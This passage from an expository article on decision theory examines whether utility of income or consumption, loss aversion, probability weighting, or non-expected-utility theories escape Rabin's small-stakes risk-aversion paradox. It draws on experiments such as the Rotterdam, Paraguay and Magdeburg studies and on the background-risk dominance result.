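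That is a reasonable defense of expected utility as a rough description of how people choose in particular settings. It is less useful to someone who wants the theory as a standard of consistent choice, because the income agent makes opposite choices between the same final outcomes.

Peter Wakker, a decision theorist and co-author of *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, rejects the claim that utility of income rescues expected utility. He and his co-authors argue that utility of income is another name for reference dependence, in which people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point that can move. Bleichrodt and colleagues say that Rubinstein treats expected utility as abstract mathematics, whereas economists usually mean a theory of rational decisions about money and other ordinary outcomes.

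They make the difference precise by writing final wealth as the reference point plus the change from it. There are then two ways to make someone $1,000 richer before a lose $10/gain $11 bet. The first adds the $1,000 to her reference point, so she still sees a loss of $10 or a gain of $11. The second leaves the reference point alone and adds the $1,000 to every outcome, so she chooses between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $990 or $1,011. If the reference point never moves, the income model is the final-wealth model measured from a different starting point. It escapes Rabin's theorem only when the reference point moves with wealth, because refusing the bet in the first case then implies nothing about refusing it in the second.

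Bleichrodt and colleagues compared two versions of the same choice with 77 students in Rotterdam. In one version, the students received an extra payment and could then risk losing €10 to gain €11. In the other, most of that payment was part of the choice, so they chose between €10 for certain and a gamble for €21 or nothing. The final sums and the odds, which were close to even, were the same in both versions. In the first version, 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% in the second. The gap is modest, but there should be none if only final wealth matters.

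The disagreement with Rubinstein is partly about what to call "expected utility." Both sides accept that the income agent satisfies the axioms as long as her reference point stays fixed, and that her choices can conflict when it moves. But the name matters if someone recommends expected utility because it is rational. Bleichrodt and colleagues report wide, though not universal, agreement that it is irrational to let the framing of an outcome change one's choice.

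### Utility of consumption

Textbooks often define utility over consumption, the goods and services a person uses, rather than over wealth or income. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, tested whether this makes small-stakes caution easier to explain. She gave 188 people from farming households in rural Paraguay 8,000 guaraníes each, about two thirds of a day's wages, and let them bet any multiple of 2,000 on the roll of a die. Depending on the roll, they got back between nothing and 2.5 times their bet, for an average gain of 25%. She used survey data on their incomes to estimate how risk averse each person had to be under different assumptions about utility.

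| What utility is about | Average lower bound on relative risk aversion |
|---|---|
| Winnings alone | 0.81 |
| Consumption, with all winnings spent that day | 1.92 |
| Consumption, with saving allowed | 2,428 |
| Consumption, with saving and a very uncertain income | 608 |
| Physical wealth plus winnings | 2,062 |

A person who can save can spread a windfall over the rest of her life, so it changes each day's consumption very little. At the 17.5% annual interest rate that Schechter assumed, she should bet like someone 2,382 times richer who can't save. A bet that is large relative to one day's income becomes tiny when spread over a lifetime, and only extreme curvature in her utility function can explain why she refuses it. Utility of consumption therefore behaves almost like utility of wealth, so defining utility over consumption does not avoid Rabin's problem.

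The averages are imprecise, and a few players with very high incomes have extremely large coefficients that pull them up. Even so, the estimate is 608 when each farmer faces an even chance of earning either 0.25 or 1.75 times her usual income for the rest of her life. Schechter included this extreme background risk because uncertainty about income can make people more cautious about other gambles.

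She concludes that the players judged the game apart from the rest of their finances. One farmer said afterwards that he was going to get drunk, because the money was not part of his salary and his wife had no claim to it. If he did spend it all that day, the assumption of no saving was correct for him, and extreme curvature isn't needed to explain his caution. But it is much harder to believe that all 188 players had similar plans.

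## Do rival theories of choice escape the problem?

Rabin and Thaler attributed caution about small bets to narrow framing combined with loss aversion. A loss-averse person measures gains and losses from some reference point and gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. Loss aversion is central to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992. In that theory the reference point is usually a person's current situation, and people also give distorted weights to probabilities.

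### Loss aversion and narrow framing

Suppose a person weights losses twice as heavily as gains, and her utility is otherwise linear. She refuses the 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth, because the loss counts as 200 and the gain as 110. But she accepts any 50-50 bet where the gain is more than twice the loss, so she will risk losing $10,000 for an equal chance of gaining anything above $20,000. Her caution comes only from the bend in her utility at her current wealth, and that bend moves when her wealth changes, so Rabin's proof fails for the same reason as in the income model.

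Loss aversion leads someone to refuse a small favorable bet only if she considers the bet alone. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people weight losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If this is the only distortion, Samuelson's colleague refuses a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, because the weighted loss of 225 exceeds the gain of 200. If he considers two such bets together, he has a one-in-four chance of gaining $400, an even chance of gaining $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. With the loss weighted as before, the average is +37.5, so he accepts. This explains why he wanted the hundred bets, but it also means that someone who considers a new bet together with her other risks may well take it, even if she strongly dislikes losses.

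### Losses or probabilities?

A person could also refuse the small bet because she gives too little weight to the chance of winning. Rank-dependent utility still assumes that people judge outcomes by final wealth, but it weights each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. If she gives a 50% chance of winning a weight below 47.6%, she refuses the lose $10/gain $11 bet. Experiments usually find a weight below that, and Tversky and Kahneman's estimate was 42%.

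Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this explanation on their 77 Rotterdam students. They first used choices among gambles with only gains to find the probability that each student treated as 50%, which averaged 63%. They then offered each student a bet to lose €10 or gain €11. At even odds, 88% refused. They offered the bet again with the chance of winning set to that student's probability. The students' utility was close to a straight line, so this correction should have removed the refusals if underweighting had caused them. But 74% still refused, although a 63% chance of winning makes the bet worth €3.23 on average.

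Prospect theory lets people weight the probabilities of losses differently from those of gains, so the researchers also looked for the chance of winning at which each student gave the two probabilities equal weight. This averaged 52%, close to the true even odds, and 87% of the students refused the bet at their own figure. The students disliked losses about twice as much as they liked equal gains, which is enough to explain all these refusals at the average probabilities. Even with a 63% chance of winning, the gain adds 6.9 to the bet's value and the doubled loss subtracts 7.4.

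Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. Their averages support a large role for it, but the individual measurements were noisy, with corrected probabilities from 5% to 95%. In the framing without losses, 62% of the students still chose the safe option, a share not statistically distinguishable from half. Loss aversion cannot explain those choices if the students' reference point was zero, and the researchers attribute the remaining caution to probability weighting among gains.

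### Refusing gambles that have no losses

Cox and Sadiraj construct a version of the paradox in which every payoff is positive. Suppose a person prefers x dollars for certain to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. Under expected utility, this preference implies the inequality that Rabin's proof starts from, with the prize x in place of wealth. The rest of the proof then applies to prizes as it did to wealth, so the paradox also affects the income model. Under that model, the person must prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any other sum, however large.

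The prospect-theory version needs a more favorable gamble, because probability weighting can already explain why someone refuses the original one. If the better of two equally likely gains gets a weight of 0.42 and the worse gets 0.58, the extra $110 counts as 46.2 and the missing $100 as 58. Cox and Sadiraj therefore replace x − 100 with x − 75. The missing $75 counts as only 43.5, less than the extra $110, so only curvature in the value function can explain a refusal. A person who refuses for every x above 75 must again prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any other sum, however large.

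Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether anyone has such preferences, and prospect theory does not predict them. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the value of a gain of x dollars is x^0.88. With this curvature, a person accepts the gamble once x is above roughly $180.

The evidence on the premise is mixed. The Calcutta experiment is relevant because every payoff was positive. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2008), in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, report that 8 of the 30 students refused the gamble over a wide enough range of sums to imply absurd choices under both expected utility and prospect theory with a reference point of zero. They also asked 42 adults in Magdeburg to choose between a certain sum, ranging from about €3,000 to €110,000, and an even chance of €100 less or €110 more. They estimate that 54% had preferences with absurd implications under expected utility.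 The Magdeburg choices paid out only if the experimenter won two roulette bets in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,444. By contrast, students in the experiment by Harrison and colleagues usually took the gamble when the certain sum was $120 or more.

A defender of prospect theory can also say that the certain sum becomes the reference point. Then x − 75 counts as a loss of $75 for any x, and loss aversion explains the refusal without any curvature. Someone with this reference point should make the same choice at every x, but Cox and colleagues found that 77% of the Calcutta students did not. Random mistakes would produce some of that switching. The trend across sums was weak in Calcutta but clear in Magdeburg.

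### Theories without the independence axiom

Other theories keep the assumption that people judge outcomes by final wealth but drop the independence axiom. Safra and Segal show that many of these theories still face Rabin's problem. They use Mark Machina's concept of a local utility function. Just as a smooth curve looks almost straight near any one point, a person with smooth preferences behaves almost like an expected-utility maximizer when she compares gambles close to a given one. Her local utility function is the utility function that describes those comparisons.

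Expected utility theory describes all of a person's choices with one utility function. In the rival theories, the function can change from gamble to gamble, so her refusals of a small bet at wealth levels of $50,000 and $60,000 may reflect two different functions. Combining those refusals, as Rabin's proof does, then requires a further assumption about how the two functions are related.

Machina proposed two such assumptions:

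- Within each local utility function, absolute risk aversion never rises with wealth.
- When she moves to a better gamble, meaning one that dominates the old one, her local utility function becomes no less risk averse at any level of wealth.

Under the first assumption, a local function that ranks refusing the small bet above taking it at the top of a range of wealth also does so at every level below. Under the second, her refusals lower in the range carry over to the local function at the top. Either way, a single function ranks refusing above taking throughout the range, so Rabin's proof applies to it. To get from the local function back to her actual choices, Safra and Segal must also assume that a mixture of two gambles is at least as good as the worse of them.

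The resulting numbers barely differ from those for expected utility. Someone who refuses the lose $100/gain $110 bet over a range of about $30,000 must also refuse a gamble that pays her $999,890 with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise costs her $30,110. If both of Machina's assumptions are consistently reversed, she still makes absurd choices, such as turning down a gamble with a one-in-four chance of winning $10 million and a three-in-four chance of losing $3,450. Safra and Segal call the experimental evidence on the second assumption inconclusive, but weakening an axiom does not let a theory avoid their result unless its local functions change irregularly or have kinks.

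Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion has a kink at the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person considers as good as the gamble. In Safra and Segal's example, each dollar above that amount counts half as much as each dollar below it. The person refuses to risk $100 on a coin flip for less than $200, but she accepts any such bet that offers more than twice what she could lose. Her choices are as reasonable as the loss-averse person's, and she considers only final wealth.

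But this works only if she has no other risks. Suppose she already faces an even chance of becoming $10,000 richer or poorer, which she considers as bad as a sure loss of $3,333. She is then offered the lose $100/gain $110 bet. Whether she wins or loses it, the larger risk leaves her far above or far below the kink, where her utility is straight. The bet is therefore worth its full average gain of $5 to her. She would even accept a lose $100/gain $101 bet.

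Safra and Segal's 2008 companion article extends the problem to a broad class of risk-averse preferences. Under these preferences, a person who refuses a small favorable bet whatever her background risk must also refuse extremely favorable large bets. Bleichrodt and colleagues object that it is implausible that her refusal never depends on background risk. If they are right, theories such as Gul's avoid the absurd refusals of large bets but must still explain why people with substantial background risk turn down the small one.

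### Distorted probabilities

In Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987, utility is a straight line in money, and a person is cautious because she gives too little weight to her chances of the better outcomes. If she treats an even chance of winning as 42%, she refuses the bet to lose $100 or gain $110, but at the same odds she will risk $10,000 to gain anything above about $13,810. She needs the same ratio of gain to loss at every scale, so Rabin's argument does not apply to her.

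In *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion*, Sadiraj makes a parallel argument about how a person treats probabilities. An urn holds 100 balls. Ten white balls pay $1,000 each, some green balls pay $4,000 each, and the remaining black balls pay nothing. A second urn replaces the ten white balls with five more green and five more black, which raises the average payoff by $100. Suppose a person prefers the first urn however many green balls it contains, from 0 to 90 in steps of five.

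When there are no green balls, she compares a 10% chance of $1,000 with a 5% chance of $4,000. If she prefers the first, then in Yaari's theory a 10% chance must have at least four times the weight of a 5% chance, so the second 5% adds at least three times as much weight as the first. If she makes the same choice each time five more green balls are added, every further 5% adds at least three times as much weight as the one before. An even chance of winning, which is made up of the first ten of these twenty steps, therefore has at most 1/59,050 of the weight of certainty. She must then prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $5.9 million.

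The same calculation applies to prizes of $40 and $10, or of $40 million and $10 million, because only their ratio matters. Expected utility theory avoids this difficulty, because a person prefers the first urn in every case if $1,000 is worth more than half as much to her as $4,000, which requires only modest curvature in her utility function. Both kinds of argument can be made against rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, which distort both money and probabilities.

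Cox and colleagues offered Magdeburg students nine choices of this kind, with prizes of €40 and €10 and probabilities that changed in steps of ten percentage points. Of the 30 students with usable answers, 13 made choices that have implausible implications under Yaari's theory. The theory implies that one of these students would prefer €4,000 for certain to an even chance of €976,000. According to later estimates reported by Sadiraj, 65% of subjects in Magdeburg and 72% in a similar Calcutta experiment favored the safer option throughout. The steps in these experiments are coarse, so the implied choices are less extreme than in the urn example. But the evidence for this premise is at least as strong as the evidence that people refuse Rabin's small bet at many levels of wealth.

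### When background risk makes the bet dominant

All of these theories assume a particular way of valuing gambles. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) assume only that a person never chooses an option that is first-order stochastically dominated. They show that with enough independent background risk, taking any small favorable bet dominates refusing it.

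Whether the lose $10/gain $11 bet helps someone reach a target level of wealth depends on her other risks. Winning lifts her over the target if she would otherwise have ended up less than $11 short, and losing drops her below it if she would have ended up less than $10 above. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the bet improves her chance of reaching the target if her other risks are more likely to leave her in the $11 just below it than in the $10 just above it. If this holds for every target, taking the bet dominates refusing it.

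The condition can fail where the probability density of her wealth rises steeply, because a narrow band just above the target may then contain more probability than a slightly wider band below it. Mu and colleagues call the measure of the steepest proportional rise the exponential size of the background risk. If the size is $110, the density grows by at most about 1/110 of its value per dollar. They measure the bet's risk with Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano's index of riskiness, which is one divided by the constant absolute risk aversion at which a person is indifferent to the bet. For lose $10/gain $11, that risk aversion is about 0.0091 per dollar, so the index is about $110.

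By their theorem, a favorable bet is dominant if its riskiness index is no greater than the exponential size of the background risk. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides, has a standard deviation of √2 times its exponential size. The lose $10/gain $11 bet has a riskiness index of about $110, so it is dominant once the standard deviation reaches 110 × √2, or about $156. The table gives the required standard deviation for other bets and distributions.

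| Bet | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with average wealth of $100,000 and a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $10/gain $11 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
| lose $100/gain $110 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| lose $500/gain $550 | $7,784 | $9,983 | $23,525 |

These are modest amounts for anyone with savings. Mu and colleagues put the standard deviation of a $100,000 investment in a stock index fund at about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

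The theorem makes the strong assumption that, before the bet, a person's wealth has no lower limit and the probability of extreme losses doesn't shrink faster than exponentially. If her wealth did have a lower limit, taking the bet would make a slightly worse outcome possible, and a sufficiently fearful person could refuse for that reason alone. A normal distribution fails the second condition because its tail is too thin. Bankruptcy or another form of limited liability removes the need for this assumption, because a person whose wealth cannot end up below zero doesn't care how far below zero it would otherwise have fallen. The last column of the table includes a floor for this reason.

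Constant absolute risk aversion is only an apparent counterexample. A person with such preferences normally ignores independent background risk. But if she refuses the bet without background risk, any background risk large enough for the theorem (without a floor) gives her an expected utility of minus infinity whether or not she takes the bet. Expected utility theory then cannot rank her options.

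With enough background risk, a person who takes all her risks into account and respects dominance has to accept the small bet. Loss aversion, disappointment aversion and distorted probabilities can explain a refusal only if she also frames the bet narrowly, considering it apart from her other risks. The bet isn't dominant on its own, so she can overlook that accepting is better. Refusing still leaves her with worse overall chances than accepting.

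Under prospect theory, even less background risk is enough to make a person accept a small bet. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a person who adds the lose $10/gain $11 bet to her other risks accepts it once the standard deviation of those risks exceeds $62, whether they follow a Laplace, logistic or normal distribution. Yet when Barberis and colleagues surveyed bank clients with median wealth above $10 million, 71% said they would refuse a lose $500/gain $550 bet.
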